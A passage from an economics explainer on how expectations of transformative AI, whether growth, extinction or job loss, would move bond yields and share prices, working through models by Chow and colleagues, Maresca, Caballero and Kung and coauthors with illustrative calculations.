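| 10% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 9.9% |

Explosive growth and extinction have almost the same effect on the yield of a thirty-year bond. If growth accelerates, people thirty years from now will spend about twenty times as much as people do today, so a dollar repaid to them is worth a twentieth of a dollar now, which is almost as little as it would be worth after extinction. Nearly all of the bond's price therefore comes from the futures in which nothing unusual happens, so even a one-in-four chance of explosive growth or extinction adds less than a percentage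 point to the yield. Nobody knows to within a point what the yield would be without AI, so a yield of 2.75% can't rule out such a chance.

The ten-year yield is much more informative. Halperin put it at 1.8% when he spoke to Benzell and Fradkin. If investors saw an even chance of either event within the decade, it should be 7% or more. The essay's claim that investors reject timelines of ten years or less therefore looks well supported, but its claim about thirty to fifty years looks too strong.

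### What the view implies for shares

Share prices are a more obvious place to look for expectations about AI, but Chow and colleagues think they are much harder to interpret. If dividends grow at a rate g for ever and buyers require a return of r, then

price ÷ dividend = 1/(r − g)

On this view, faster growth raises r as well as g. Leaving risk aside and putting in the rule of thumb for r gives

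price ÷ dividend = 1/(impatience + (η − 1) × g)

At η = 1, growth doesn't change the price of shares relative to their dividends, because the higher interest rate exactly cancels the higher dividends. Faster growth makes shares cheaper relative to their dividends if η is above 1, and more expensive if it is below 1. The next table adds an equity premium of 3% to the required return and sets impatience at 1%.

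| Price ÷ dividend | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 33 | 50 |
| η = 1 | 25 | 25 |
| η = 2 | 17 | 12.5 |

Today's dividend is the same in both columns, so these are also changes in today's share price. Economists disagree about which row is right. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually choose an η above 1, while specialists in asset prices usually choose one below it. They also cite an estimate from mortgage borrowers' choices that amounts to η = 10, at which good news about growth would make shares fall steeply. (One sentence of the draft states the condition the wrong way round, but this example has it right.)

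The prospect of extinction lowers share prices for any value of η. A 1% annual risk of extinction raises the required return by one percentage point but does not change dividend growth, so the price-dividend ratio in the middle row falls from 25 to 20.

The formula assumes that dividends grow in step with people's spending, but automation could make dividends grow faster. If capital's share of income rose from 40% to nearly 100%, profits would be up to two and a half times as large as growth alone would make them. But today's shareholders might not receive them. The company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on a stock exchange, it may have promised to give away profits above some level, or a government may nationalise it. So expecting fast growth gives the couple a reason to buy shares only if they also believe that profits will outgrow spending and that the firms whose shares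 they can buy will earn those profits.

### Whether extra money would still be useful

Chow and colleagues accept the logic of Decker's objection in Marginal Revolution, that better goods may keep an extra dollar useful to people who are already rich. They cite a result by Trammell in which new goods keep the value of extra spending high forever. In that case, interest rates do not respond to faster growth at all, though expected extinction would still raise them.

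New goods would have to make each dollar about 30% more useful every year to cancel the effect of 30% growth at η = 1. A treatment that added decades of healthy life might do that for a while, since people with plenty of everything else would pay a great deal for it. But new goods also appeared throughout the thirty years of cross-country data, and real rates still tended to rise with expected growth. New goods may be one reason why the estimated effect is nearer 0.5 than 1. The objection is a good reason to expect a smaller rise in rates. Rates could fall, as Decker suggests, only if new goods added far more to the usefulness of each dollar than they have in the past, which is possible with a technology as unusual as transformative AI.

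Caring about status has a similar effect. If people cared only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, growth that made everyone equally richer would leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged. Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still rise as long as people also care somewhat about what they themselves can buy.

### Whose expectations count

Fradkin asked Halperin whether everyone has to believe in transformative AI before rates move. Halperin answered that asset prices reflect something like an average of people's beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by willingness to take risks. A small group of believers would therefore move rates only a little, however sure they were.

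Few investors trade on thirty-year views, and those who expect extinction have little reason to. For them, a bet against long bonds pays only if other investors come to share their view before extinction happens. Someone who bets correctly on explosive growth may make their profit when money has become much less useful. People who expect either outcome can also save less, which doesn't require a trade. But a young engineer with few savings can't reduce them by much, and no bank lends against income that AI might bring in twenty years. These obstacles make it more plausible that rates could stay low even if many well-informed people expected transformative AI.

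Limits on borrowing matter even more if AI enriches only some people. The 2023 essay argues that the newly rich would dominate the market because of their wealth, and that 30% growth couldn't happen without benefits across the whole economy. The claim about growth is doubtful, since an economy in which machines build machines can grow as fast as its owners reinvest, even as wages become a negligible part of income. The claim about the rich depends on whether they can borrow before they are rich. In one model in the November 2023 draft, nobody can borrow, and the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. Growth then raises the rate only if that person's income rises with the economy's. The couple who expect to lose their wages are keen to save, but they expect their income to fall.

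Benzell objected for a different reason. He thought that AI could take over 60% or 70% of jobs, and cut the labour share from 60% to 20%, without raising rates much, because the world had so much saving to invest. Halperin replied that this would be a big change but not the transformation his paper is about, and Benzell accepted the point. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it limits what the couple can learn from interest rates, because in Benzell's scenario they could lose their jobs without rates rising much first.

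Central banks could also hold yields down by keeping their policy rate low or buying bonds. This can work for some years because prices and wages adjust slowly. If the real rate stays too low for longer, people and firms try to spend more than the economy can produce, and inflation rises until the central bank lets rates rise. A central bank therefore can't hold yields down for thirty years, but it has more influence over ten, which somewhat weakens the evidence from the ten-year yield.

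### When the bad outcome is poverty

Fradkin's main objection was that people also imagine outcomes between death and utopia, and may save as a precaution against them. Someone who expects to be poor has a strong reason to buy bonds, unlike someone who expects to die. Chow and colleagues account for this precautionary saving in their correction for uncertainty, which lowers the safe interest rate.

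A modest chance of poverty can lower interest rates more than an equal chance of riches raises them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of explosive growth, a 20% chance that people will spend half as much as they do today, and a 60% chance of ordinary growth. The yield on the thirty-year bond from the earlier table then falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, even though average spending in thirty years is nearly three times what it would be without AI.

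## The view that competition to own AI raises interest rates further

The couple who expect to lose their wages want to save, and extra saving normally lowers interest rates because it leaves more money available to lend. In Maresca's 2025 model, interest rates rise steeply even though households save far more than people do today, because these households want to own capital rather than lend. Whoever owns capital when AI arrives will collect the pay that workers lose, so anyone who lends out their savings gives up a share of that pay and wants a high interest rate to make up for it.

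Maresca, a doctoral student at New York University, calls this a "zero-sum contest for control over AI resources". The model takes the effect of faster growth from Chow and colleagues, leaves out extinction and adds the contest.

### Who collects the wages

The model has many identical households, with the same wealth, pay and beliefs about AI. Each year a household can spend its income, buy capital or lend to another household through a bond. Because the households are identical, they would all want to lend or all want to borrow at the same time, so they never trade bonds. The model's interest rate is the rate at which no household wants to lend or borrow.

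Firms combine capital and labour according to

output = capital^0.36 × (productivity × labour)^0.64

This is a Cobb-Douglas production function, the σ = 1 case, in which capital earns 36% of income and labour earns 64%, however much capital there is.

Productivity grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, and by 30% a year afterwards. Maresca takes the 30% from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive growth. Households don't know the arrival date, but they assign a probability to each coming year. When a year passes without AI, they shift its probability to the years that remain. The economy can follow one path for each possible arrival date, plus one on which AI never arrives. Maresca solves the model backwards from a distant year in which the economy has settled down.

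When AI arrives, it takes over all human work at once. One unit of AI labour replaces each worker and earns the same wage, so the total amount of labour stays the same. Nobody can build more units, which is a large simplification.

Labour therefore still earns 64% of national income after AI arrives. The machine economies described earlier, where capital's share rises towards 100%, work differently. Here the division between capital and labour never changes, but the 64% stops going to workers and goes to the households that control the AI. A household's part of it depends on its capital at the moment of arrival:

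units of AI labour received = (own capital ÷ average capital)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the household's wealth sensitivity. The table shows how many units of AI labour a household would receive at different values of λ.

| Household's capital | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| The average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% above the average | 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
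| Twice the average | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

At λ = 0, wealth makes no difference. This case could represent a government that gives every household an AI worker to replace its lost wage, or an AI that speeds up growth without taking anyone's job, since household incomes are the same in both. Only the growth effect remains, so λ = 0 serves as the benchmark.

At λ = 1, households receive AI labour in proportion to their capital, while at large values nearly all of it goes to the richest households. That might happen if people could own AI labour only by investing in private AI companies, and only the rich had enough money to do so. Maresca thinks a λ of 1 or more is plausible, though others could reasonably doubt that households gain AI labour through their wealth in this way at all.

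The formula works only when households are close to equal. If half of them owned 1.5 times the average and the other half owned 0.5 times, then at λ = 2 they would receive 2.25 and 0.25 units each, which together is 25% more AI labour than exists. This doesn't happen in the model because households start equal and make the same choices.

### Why the bond rate rises above the rental rate

A household has to be content with its choices about both bonds and capital, so the model has an Euler equation for each. Write u′(c) for the value of one more dollar to a household that spends c. Write β (beta) for the discount factor, which measures impatience: at β = 0.99, households value a benefit next year 1% less than the same benefit now. For a bond that pays the rate r_b, the condition is the familiar one:

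u′(c now) = β × (1 + r_b) × expected u′(c next year)

The expectation averages over the future in which AI arrives next year and the future in which it doesn't. For capital that earns the rental rate r_k, the equation has a second term:

u′(c now) = β × expected [(1 + r_k) × u′(c next year)] + p × (λ ÷ k) × V

Here p is the chance that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital, and V is the value to the household of everything that one unit of AI labour would earn from then on:

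V = β × w₁ × u′(c₁) + β² × w₂ × u′(c₂) + β³ × w₃ × u′(c₃) + …

The w's are the wages of AI labour in the years after arrival, and the c's are what the household spends in those years.

The term containing V is the strategic premium. Its middle part, λ ÷ k, comes from the sharing rule, under which a household with average capital gets λ% more AI labour if it increases its capital by 1%. The premium appears only in the equation for capital because bonds don't count in the sharing rule.

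Combining the two equations gives, roughly,

bond rate ≈ rental rate + p × λ × (value of all future AI pay ÷ value of capital)

The bond rate has to be higher than the return on capital. If both were 3%, any household could borrow to buy capital and get a bigger share of future AI labour at no net cost. Every household would try to borrow without limit and none would lend, so the bond rate would have to rise until borrowing to buy capital was no longer worthwhile. There is no gap before anyone has thought of transformative AI, because p is zero, or after it arrives, because the shares are then fixed.

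The premium determines the gap between the two rates but not their level. A gap of five points could mean bonds at 8% and capital at 3%, or bonds at 3% and capital at −2%. At first, most of the change is in the bond rate, because the rental rate depends on the amount of capital, which households can't change much in a year. As they build more capital, the rental rate falls.

### An example with a 1% chance of arrival

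The model's parameters give a rough estimate of the premium. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Maresca's results, and assume η = 1, β = 0.99, λ = 1 and capital that loses 2.5% of its value a year.

Before anyone expects AI, a household that spends $100,000 a year owns about $950,000 of capital, on which it earns 2.8% after depreciation. With η = 1 and β = 0.99, a household spends 1% of its total wealth each year, including the value of its future pay, so its wealth equals 100 years of spending. Capital makes up nine or ten of those years and future pay the rest. This remains roughly true after AI arrives, except that the pay then comes from AI labour. All future AI pay has a present value of about 95 years of current spending, or $9.5 million, which is ten times the household's capital.

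One more dollar of capital increases the household's holding, and its share of the $9.5 million, by one part in 950,000, which is worth $10. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving next year, the extra dollar is worth an expected 10 cents on top of the 2.8 cents it earns in production. So the strategic premium is about 10 percentage points, and a household would want nearly 13% interest to lend the dollar instead.

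The premium comes almost entirely from the change in who receives the wages, and the 30% growth rate has almost no effect on it. Faster growth raises AI's wages, but it also makes households richer, and at η = 1 they value each extra dollar less in exact proportion. If AI took every job and growth stayed at 1.8%, the premium would still be about 9 points.

But the cancellation happens only at η = 1. At η = 2, households growing richer by 30% a year soon gain little from an extra dollar, and a 1% chance of arrival adds well under one percentage point to the bond rate. If 30% growth lasts for ever, V is infinite below about η = 0.96 and the model has no solution. Economists use values of η that differ by more than this. With a higher η, expected growth raises interest rates more and the contest for AI labour raises them less.

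The premium is also 10 points only before households respond to it by saving more. Suppose the household starts saving 80% of what it produces, up from about 29% (both figures include replacing worn-out capital). Its spending falls from $100,000 to about $28,000 a year. It then values a dollar of present spending about three and a half times as much as before, so it will give up fewer dollars now for the same future income. All future AI pay is now worth about $2.7 million to it in present dollars. Its capital has grown to about $1.04 million, as has every other household's, so one more dollar buys a smaller share. The expected gain from that extra dollar falls to about 2.6 cents.

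If the 1% chance persisted year after year, households would keep building capital until the rental rate was close to zero. By then they would be saving around 60% of output, and the bond rate would have returned to about 3%. The premium would remain, but as a low return on capital rather than a high return on bonds. In this model, competition for AI can hold the bond rate far above normal only while households are still building up capital.

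### The rates under two sets of forecasts

Maresca runs the model with two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive. One is based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher. In a 2022 update, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The other is based on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting website. In February 2025, the median answer was April 2030, and the middle half of the probability fell between October 2026 and April 2038.

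The table shows the interest rates in the first year after households adopt these beliefs.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

In the first row, growth alone raises the thirty-year rate a lot but the one-year rate hardly at all. Households that expect to be rich want to spend more now, so for the first 5 to 12 years they run down the capital stock to spend more than the economy produces. But with λ = 0 there is no strategic premium, so the one-year rate stays close to the rental rate, which rises only as capital becomes scarcer. The thirty-year rate rises much more because a thirty-year loan will probably still be outstanding when AI arrives.

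Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 more than triples the one-year rate. The example helps explain the size of the increase. If households save 80% of output, and each percentage point of probability adds a little under 3 points to the rate, then a rate of 9.85% corresponds to about a 2.5% chance that AI arrives in the first year, which is close to what Cotra's forecast of 15% by 2030 implies. The Metaculus forecasts put much more probability on the next few years, so the one-year rate is correspondingly higher.

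Raising λ further makes much less difference. With spending and capital unchanged, going from λ = 1 to λ = 4 would quadruple the premium, yet under Cotra's forecasts the one-year rate rises by only about one percentage point. Households spend even less, which offsets most of the increase. For the Euler equation to hold at λ = 4, their first-year spending must be less than a third of what it is at λ = 1. The model's interest rates therefore depend heavily on whether wealth affects a household's share of future AI, but only slightly on whether the rich get more than a proportional share.

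The contest would increase losses for holders of long bonds. If yields start at 3%, growth alone would cut the price of a thirty-year bond by about 70% under Cotra's forecasts. Adding the contest at λ = 1 would raise the loss to more than 90%.

The rates also change over time if AI fails to arrive. Under the Metaculus forecasts, the one-year rate rises sharply for the first five years and then falls. Under Cotra's, it rises gradually and later falls a little. The rental rate, which is the return on machines and buildings, falls in most cases because households keep adding capital while the number of workers stays the same. In the model, households accept this poor return while they wait because they expect so much from AI, so a falling rental rate need not mean that AI has been a disappointment.

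When AI does arrive, the interest rate moves towards a new long-run level. Maresca's text gives this level as about 35%, but the paper's own formula gives less:

long-run interest rate = (1 + growth)^η ÷ β − 1 = 1.30 ÷ 0.99 − 1 ≈ 31%

A discount factor of 0.96 would produce 35%, but it would also make the rate before anyone expected AI about 6%, rather than the paper's figure of around 3%. The rates in the table start from about 3%, so they appear to be based on a factor of 0.99, and the slip probably doesn't affect them.

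### How dated the forecasts are

Both sets of forecasts are now old. By mid-2026, the median answer on Metaculus had moved to November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. These dates are slightly later overall, but the forecasts were also made more than a year later. The median was about four and a half years away, down from about five, and forecasters still saw a one-in-four chance within a little under two years. Running the model on the newer forecasts would therefore probably give one-year rates at least as high as those in the table.

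Cotra's 2026 views cover shorter periods and different milestones from the 2022 forecast, so they can't simply replace it. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year. In the 2022 forecast, the chance of transformative AI by 2030 was only 15%. In August, the blog's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) compared a set of smaller predictions with what had happened, and found that AI was reaching those milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected in January. Cotra added that this was no reason to mechanically raise the chances of the extreme outcomes.

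A more serious problem with the Metaculus version is that it combines the site's dates with effects its forecasters don't expect. The dates come from a question about when someone will announce a general AI system. In the model, growth jumps to 30% and every human job disappears as soon as that happens. Metaculus forecasters expect world growth of about 7.4% five years after such a system exists, with about 40% of Americans in work, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only about thirty people answered each of the growth and employment questions, so these forecasts are rough, but they are far from what the model assumes.

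If AI raised growth to 7.4% a year rather than 30%, most of the growth effect on the thirty-year rate would disappear. Suppose AI arrives ten years into a thirty-year loan. Over the remaining twenty years, growth of 30% a year multiplies output by 190, while growth of 7.4% multiplies it by about four. Slower growth would hardly change the strategic premium at η = 1, because the premium depends on wages shifting from workers to the owners of AI rather than on growth. The premium would shrink if many people kept their jobs, since there would be less wage income to compete for.

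Maresca models what would happen if everyone held such beliefs, without suggesting that ordinary households already do. Thirty-year real rates of 2.75% therefore don't contradict the model, but it makes them harder to reconcile with widespread expectations of transformative AI. A one-in-four chance of transformative AI over thirty years would add less than one percentage point to the thirty-year yield if growth were the only effect. If households were also competing for AI labour, the same chance would make them cut their spending sharply now and would raise the yield by more.

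### Saving that leaves everyone in the same place

In the λ = 1 case, households initially save about 80% of output. They continue at this rate for a long time under Cotra's forecasts, but saving falls sooner under the Metaculus forecasts. In both cases, households end up with the same shares of AI labour that they would have had anyway.

If two neighbours each own $950,000, for example, and only one saves another $95,000, then at λ = 1 the saver gets about 1.05 units of AI labour and the other gets 0.95. If both save the extra $95,000, each gets one unit, just as if neither had saved. Whatever one neighbour does, the other is better off saving, but both would prefer an agreement to save less. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. An agreement among millions of households isn't practical, but a government could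 have much the same effect by promising to share AI income equally. If people believed the promise, λ would be zero and they would stop competing even before AI arrived.

The extra saving pays for capital that makes the economy more productive. Maresca notes that even if AI never arrives, households will eventually be able to spend more than they would have otherwise. The saving might also pay for data centres and bring AI forward, which would benefit everyone who wants it sooner. The model can't include this effect because its arrival probabilities don't depend on how much people invest. Maresca accepts this gap and says the paper is about interest rates and isn't meant to make strong claims about welfare. So the prisoner's dilemma describes the competition for shares well, but it doesn't establish that people would be saving too much overall.

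Maresca also concedes that a saving rate of 80% is extreme. Adding limits on borrowing, different beliefs about AI and a more gradual takeover of jobs would make the modelled behaviour more realistic. Maresca expects the main finding that competition can raise saving and interest rates together to still hold after these changes.

Competition to own AI may still raise interest rates further, but the size of the increase depends on the extreme saving. With η = 1, a one-year rate of 9.85% requires households to expect their spending to grow by nearly 9% over the coming year, roughly averaged across the futures with and without AI. They expect this because they have just cut their spending by nearly three-quarters, so it is due to recover and would jump if AI arrived. If real households cut their spending by only a tenth, they wouldn't expect such a rebound, and the interest rate would rise much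 less.

The desire to own capital would still have an effect, most likely on the price of capital. In the model this price can't change, because a household can always turn a dollar of spending into a dollar of new capital. In reality it takes years to build a power station or a chip factory, and nobody can quickly create another leading AI company. If people compete for assets like these, they bid up the price until a dollar buys a smaller claim on future AI, and owning the asset is no longer much more attractive than lending. The strategic premium would then raise share prices without necessarily raising bond yields much. People who already owned the right shares would gain, while a couple who started saving late would have to pay more for them.

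### Why bonds are left out of the contest

The rise in the bond rate also depends on the sharing rule's equation counting only households' capital, although Maresca describes AI labour as going to households according to their wealth. Under the equation, a household that borrows $100,000 to buy capital gets more AI labour without being any richer, and one that lends $100,000 instead of buying capital gets less without being any poorer.

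If the rule counted a household's net wealth, a bond would secure as much future AI labour as the same amount of capital. The strategic premium would then appear in both Euler equations, and the gap between the two rates would disappear. Households would still save heavily to get ahead of one another, and the rental rate would fall as capital accumulated. Because the bond rate would follow the rental rate, the same competition would lower interest rates.

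The yield the couple would demand on a government bond depends on how useful the bond would be to them on the day AI arrives. If they could sell it for a good price and immediately buy a stake in AI, it would be nearly as good as shares, and they would have no reason to demand a higher yield. If the stakes had already gone to people who owned the companies, or the bond's price had collapsed, the couple would need a high yield to hold it beforehand.

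### Why nobody in the model ends up poor

These results also don't depend on the couple's worst fear, which is ending up with no wages and very little capital. In the model, every household reaches the arrival date with average capital and receives exactly one unit of AI labour, which replaces its lost wage, and it then grows richer by 30% a year. A household deciding how much to save is therefore weighing present spending against becoming even richer. The premium is large because the pay at stake is enormous and because, at η = 1, extra money is still worth enough to people who are already rich.

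Households that expected to fall behind would save to guard against poverty, and might accept a very low yield on a safe bond. Maresca names unequal starting wealth as the first extension the 2025 model needs. In the 2026 paper, households do differ and safe rates fall, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution.

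## The view that transformative AI lowers safe interest rates

In Maresca's 2025 model, everyone who expects to lose their wages can buy capital. The 2026 paper considers people who live on their wages and have no access to risky markets such as shares. When they expect AI to take their jobs, they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks). They can only lend these savings, and with so many people trying to lend, the safe interest rate falls to zero or below.

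Two other arguments for lower rates don't depend on workers' fears. The first is that AI enriches people who save a larger share of their money as they get richer, and the extra saving pushes rates down. The second is that faster growth makes the American government better able to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield on its bonds.

### Why workers would lend for almost nothing

Suppose a worker has a 5% chance of losing their job to AI in the coming year and having to halve their spending. Otherwise their spending rises by 2%. With η = 1 and impatience of 1%, the Euler equation gives a rate of 3% for someone whose job is safe and −2% for this worker. This worker would lend $1,000 today to get $980 back in a year. About half of the difference arises because the worker expects to be slightly poorer on average. The rest comes from precautionary saving, since a dollar repaid is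 worth twice as much to the worker if they have lost their job.

The worker would need less of this saving if they could insure against AI taking over their occupation, but nobody sells such a policy. Economists call markets incomplete when people can't buy protection against some risk. The worker probably can't borrow after losing the job either. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) shows that a limit on borrowing is enough to cause precautionary saving, even among people for whom an extra dollar doesn't become disproportionately more valuable as they get poorer. This saving keeps the interest rate below the level that would just offset households' impatience. At that level, households would add to their reserves without limit, while firms would want only a finite amount of capital.

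*General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (Light 2019) studies an economy in which people, much like Maresca's workers, can save only through a safe bond. It proves that for a common class of preferences, more unequal incomes lower the interest rate. But these results describe economies that have settled down and don't grow. In a fast-growing economy, the rate also depends on people who expect to become rich.

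### Why the owners don't borrow it all

The safe interest rate can stay near zero only if the owners of AI can't borrow much, or if they face so much risk that they don't want to. If they were certain that their spending would grow by 20% a year, they would borrow at any rate below 21%. They would then compete for the workers' savings and push the rate far above zero.

Maresca's results suggest that risk explains the low safe rate. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the equity premium grows from 6% to over 20%, so with a safe rate near zero, shares would return more than 20% a year on average. Anyone who could borrow at that safe rate would expect a large profit from buying shares with the money, so people who could do this and don't must fear large losses.

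The next table shows how much risk this requires. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to be close to Maresca's results, and again assume η = 1 and impatience of 1%.

| | Workers | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Change in spending next year | 90% chance of +6.7%, 10% chance of −40% | Even chance of +70% or −30% |
| Average growth in spending | 2% | 20% |
| Safe rate if that growth were certain | 3% | 21% |
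| Safe rate with the risk | 0% | 0% |

If each group does half of the economy's spending, the economy grows by 11%. At a safe rate of about zero, neither group wants to borrow from the other. If the owners hold all their wealth in shares, the shares return 21% on average.

Maresca's three headline numbers can therefore be consistent, but in this example that requires the owners to have a 50% chance of cutting their spending by 30% within a year. Share prices have fallen that far before, but shareholders' spending has moved much less. Limits on borrowing would make the result easier to produce, because owners who can't borrow can't push the interest rate up by borrowing, however rich they expect to be.

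When people can't insure their incomes, the safe interest rate can be low while the reward for risk is high. *Radner equilibrium in incomplete Levy models* (2015) derives both from incomes that change in sudden jumps, as they do when someone loses a job. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) adds that households can't buy shares in private AI companies, so even people with a brokerage account can't insure fully against AI.

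### What changed between Maresca's two models

Rates are high in Maresca's 2025 paper because lenders give up part of their share of future AI labour. In the 2026 model, households differ, and those who can't buy capital have no share to give up. Growth is also slower in the 2026 model, at 11% instead of 30%, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because growth alone hardly moved the one-year rate in the 2025 model.

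Maresca remarks that the two papers bracket the range of possibilities, but does not choose between their results. That choice depends on who does the extra saving. If it comes mostly from people like the couple, who can buy shares, much of it will go into capital. If it comes from people who keep their savings in banks and government bonds, it will push safe rates down.

People who own few shares tend to own little else, but they could still move the bond market by saving more of their wages. American workers receive about half of national income, so if they saved another tenth of their pay, they would have an extra 5% of national income to lend every year, which is enough to affect the market. There is little sign of this so far. Workers in the Boston Fed's survey who feared losing their jobs to AI were more likely than others to expect to save less.

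Although the safe rate falls to near zero in the 2026 model, bond yields fall only slightly beforehand. The abstract describes the effect as negative but muted for bonds of every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the short-term rate is 2%, and lenders see a 25% chance that it will drop to zero halfway through a ten-year loan. They then expect an average rate of 1.75% over the ten years, so the yield falls by only about a quarter of a point. In the earlier calculation based on growth alone, the same 25% chance of an acceleration raised the ten-year yield by 2 points.

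This weakens the test Chow and colleagues proposed, even for the ten-year yield, where it looked strongest. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, investors could expect AI to take most jobs within the decade without the ten-year yield changing much. Maresca therefore advises caution in reading yields as a signal of such expectations. How much weight that advice deserves depends on whether the owners would face such large risks or tight borrowing limits, because otherwise the growth effect would show up in yields.

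### Owners who save more as they get richer

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and a separate group owns all the capital. In this model, AI lowers the interest rate by making the owners richer.

The owners like having wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. The richer they are, the larger the part of their income they want to save, and the lower the return they will accept. Once the economy has settled down, the relationship is

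return that owners require = impatience ÷ (1 + θ × wealth)

where θ (theta) is the strength of the desire for wealth. At θ = 0, owners require the same return however rich they are, and the mechanism disappears.

AI makes the owners of capital richer by doing work that people used to do, because the pay for that work then goes to them. It also delays the usual fall in the return on capital, because each new AI system adds labour for other machines to work with. The return therefore stays level until firms run short of something else, such as power, data or the ability to reorganise around AI. Meanwhile, the owners require a lower return as they grow richer.

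As a result, the same economy can settle in either of two states. The next table shows both, calculated from Caballero's illustrative parameters, which don't come from any real economy.

| | Little AI | Threshold | Much AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Output | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| Wage | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

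With a capital stock of 100, owners earn the 3.0% they require. If they build a little more, capital earns less than they require. At a stock of about 104, when firms begin to use AI, it earns 2.86% but owners require 2.98%, so they let the extra machines wear out. Past the threshold of 111, owners are rich enough to accept a return lower than capital earns, and they keep building until the stock reaches 133.

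Investors who judge the returns correctly will therefore stay in the first state, even though the second is better for them and for the workers. They reach the second state only if they are too optimistic for a while. If they expect capital to earn more than it will, they bid up its price, which makes it profitable to build more capital.

Interest rates rise during this boom. Owners who expect a high return from capital won't lend for less. They have also cut their own spending to pay for the construction and expect that spending to recover, which raises the rate through the Euler equation. The return that capital actually earns during the boom is low. The rate settles below its starting level only later, when the capital is in place and the owners are richer.

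*How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article (Horwich, 2026), reports that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, though weaker investment in housing offsets this for now. That fits the early part of Caballero's story, but it fits equally well with any account in which building data centres takes a lot of money, including those in which rates never come down. It therefore doesn't show whether rates will later fall.

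### What would make the boom reverse

The optimism has to last until capital crosses the threshold. In Caballero's illustration, investors begin by expecting capital to earn an extra 5 percentage points a year, which it never does. If disappointing results take twenty years to halve that belief, capital crosses the threshold. If the belief halves in one year, share prices collapse too early, owners stop replacing capital as it wears out, and the economy gradually returns to where it started. Wages never fall below their original level in either case, so the owners who paid for the boom bear the loss.

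In a version of Caballero's paper dated May 2026, by contrast, investors can be right to be optimistic, provided that everyone else is too. This boom is much more fragile, because a loss of confidence can end it at any point, even without bad news about the technology. Lower share prices reduce investment, the economy ends up with less capital, and the pessimists turn out to be right.

The high-capital state can also disappear. If AI does less work per dollar than investors hoped, capital returns too little for them to keep building. Large government deficits can have the same effect by absorbing the owners' savings, and so can fast progress that makes last year's machines obsolete. Lenders may also charge AI projects more than they charge other borrowers. In one data-centre deal that Caballero mentions, Meta kept the debt off its balance sheet, and that debt yielded at least 1 percentage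 point more than comparable Meta bonds. With the illustrative parameters behind the table, an increase of only 0.2 points in the cost of finance would remove the high-capital state.

The fall in the interest rate is also small, at about half a percentage point, because the AI in this example adds only 7% to the economy's supply of labour. Far more capable AI could lower the rate further. If the owners became ten times as rich as they were at the start, the formula would give a rate of 0.5% once growth had stopped, provided θ stayed the same at levels of wealth nobody has experienced. Caballero bases the saving behaviour on research by Ludwig Straub and others, who find that richer households spend a smaller part of each extra dollar. This is reasonable evidence that a moderate shift of income towards owners would lower rates somewhat, but it is a poor guide to how owners would save if they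 were ten times as rich.

### A government that can more easily repay

Treasury yields have tended to fall when AI companies release major new models. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. A government repays its debts out of future surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending other than interest. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending, so the surpluses grow and the debt becomes safer.

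They put the elasticity of tax revenue at 1.07, so 10% more GDP brings in 10.7% more revenue. It is slightly above 1 because people move into higher tax brackets as their incomes rise. Spending responds far less. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on benefits and other spending set by law. This is partly because Social Security payments to current retirees rise with prices, not wages, and it takes decades for new retirees, whose pensions do reflect higher wages, to replace them.

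Kung and his coauthors calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, now about $32 trillion. If investors fully accounted for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Elsewhere, the post instead gives a fall of 1.01 points and an elasticity of 1.53. The smaller fall is more consistent with the other figures, because $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value, and a 0.7-point fall in yields would raise the price of a six-year bond by about 4%. Six years is roughly the average maturity of American government debt.

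Kung and his coauthors attribute 0.39 of the 1.01-point fall to lower expected inflation, which leaves the real yield unchanged. They attribute another 0.44 to a smaller reward for tying money up for a long time, and 0.17 to investors paying more for the convenience of an asset they can easily sell. They also assume that the underlying real rate rises roughly one for one with growth. Without that assumption, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. They therefore agree with Chow and colleagues that a perfectly safe rate would rise with growth, but argue that Treasury bonds would come closer to being perfectly safe.

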